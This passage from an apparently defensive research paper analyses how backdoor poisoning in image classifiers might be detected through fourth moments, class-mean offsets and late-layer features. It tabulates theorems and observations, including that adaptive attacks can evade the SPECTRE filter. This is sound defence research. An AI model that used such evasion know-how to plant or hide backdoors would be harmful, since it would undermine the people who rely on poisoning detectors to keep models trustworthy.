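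Other statistics of the inputs could still reveal the poison. As π falls, the poisoned points become fewer but lie further out, almost 19 standard deviations at π = 0.01%. Their contribution to the fourth moment, about πA⁴, does not shrink. The covariance filter checks fourth moments, so it could find the poisoned points without any learned features if the data were exactly normal and the sample large enough. Detection is much harder with real images, because their tails are heavier and pixel values limit how strong a trigger can be.

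Relabelled poison also has a signal unrelated to the trigger, because the poisoned points come from the source class, whose mean is 2S = 3 standard deviations from the target class mean. This offset adds about 9π to the variance along the line between the classes, or 0.09 at π = 1%. Label-consistent attacks do not have this offset, and a network trained to give both groups the same label may remove it in its later layers. A filter that succeeds against relabelled images may therefore be detecting the class offset rather than the trigger.

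### Theorems, observations and choices of statistic

| Claim | Support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor requires excess capacity | Theorem (Manoj and Blum) | Two labels, and a true rule that the learner can represent |
| No detector finds every kind of poison | Theorem (Pichler and colleagues) | Few limits on the distributions, and the poison need not work |
| A defender can either detect poison or learn a robust classifier | Theorem (Manoj and Blum) | Known set of triggers, wrong labels, exact minimisation |
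| Established attacks leave a trace in late layers | Observation, mainly on CIFAR-10 | Depends on the layer, the score and the poison rate |
| A successful attack can evade SPECTRE | Observation (Qi and colleagues) | A moderate number of poisoned images |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | Assumption, supported in eight attacks | Depends on the size of the training subsets |
| The added variance persists in the learned feature | Calculation from Seddik and Seddik's formulas | Normal data and one idealised neuron |

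None of the theorems guarantees that a poisoned deep network leaves a trace in a layer or statistic that the defender could choose in advance. But the adaptive attacks did not remove every difference, even in the one layer that Qi and colleagues examined.
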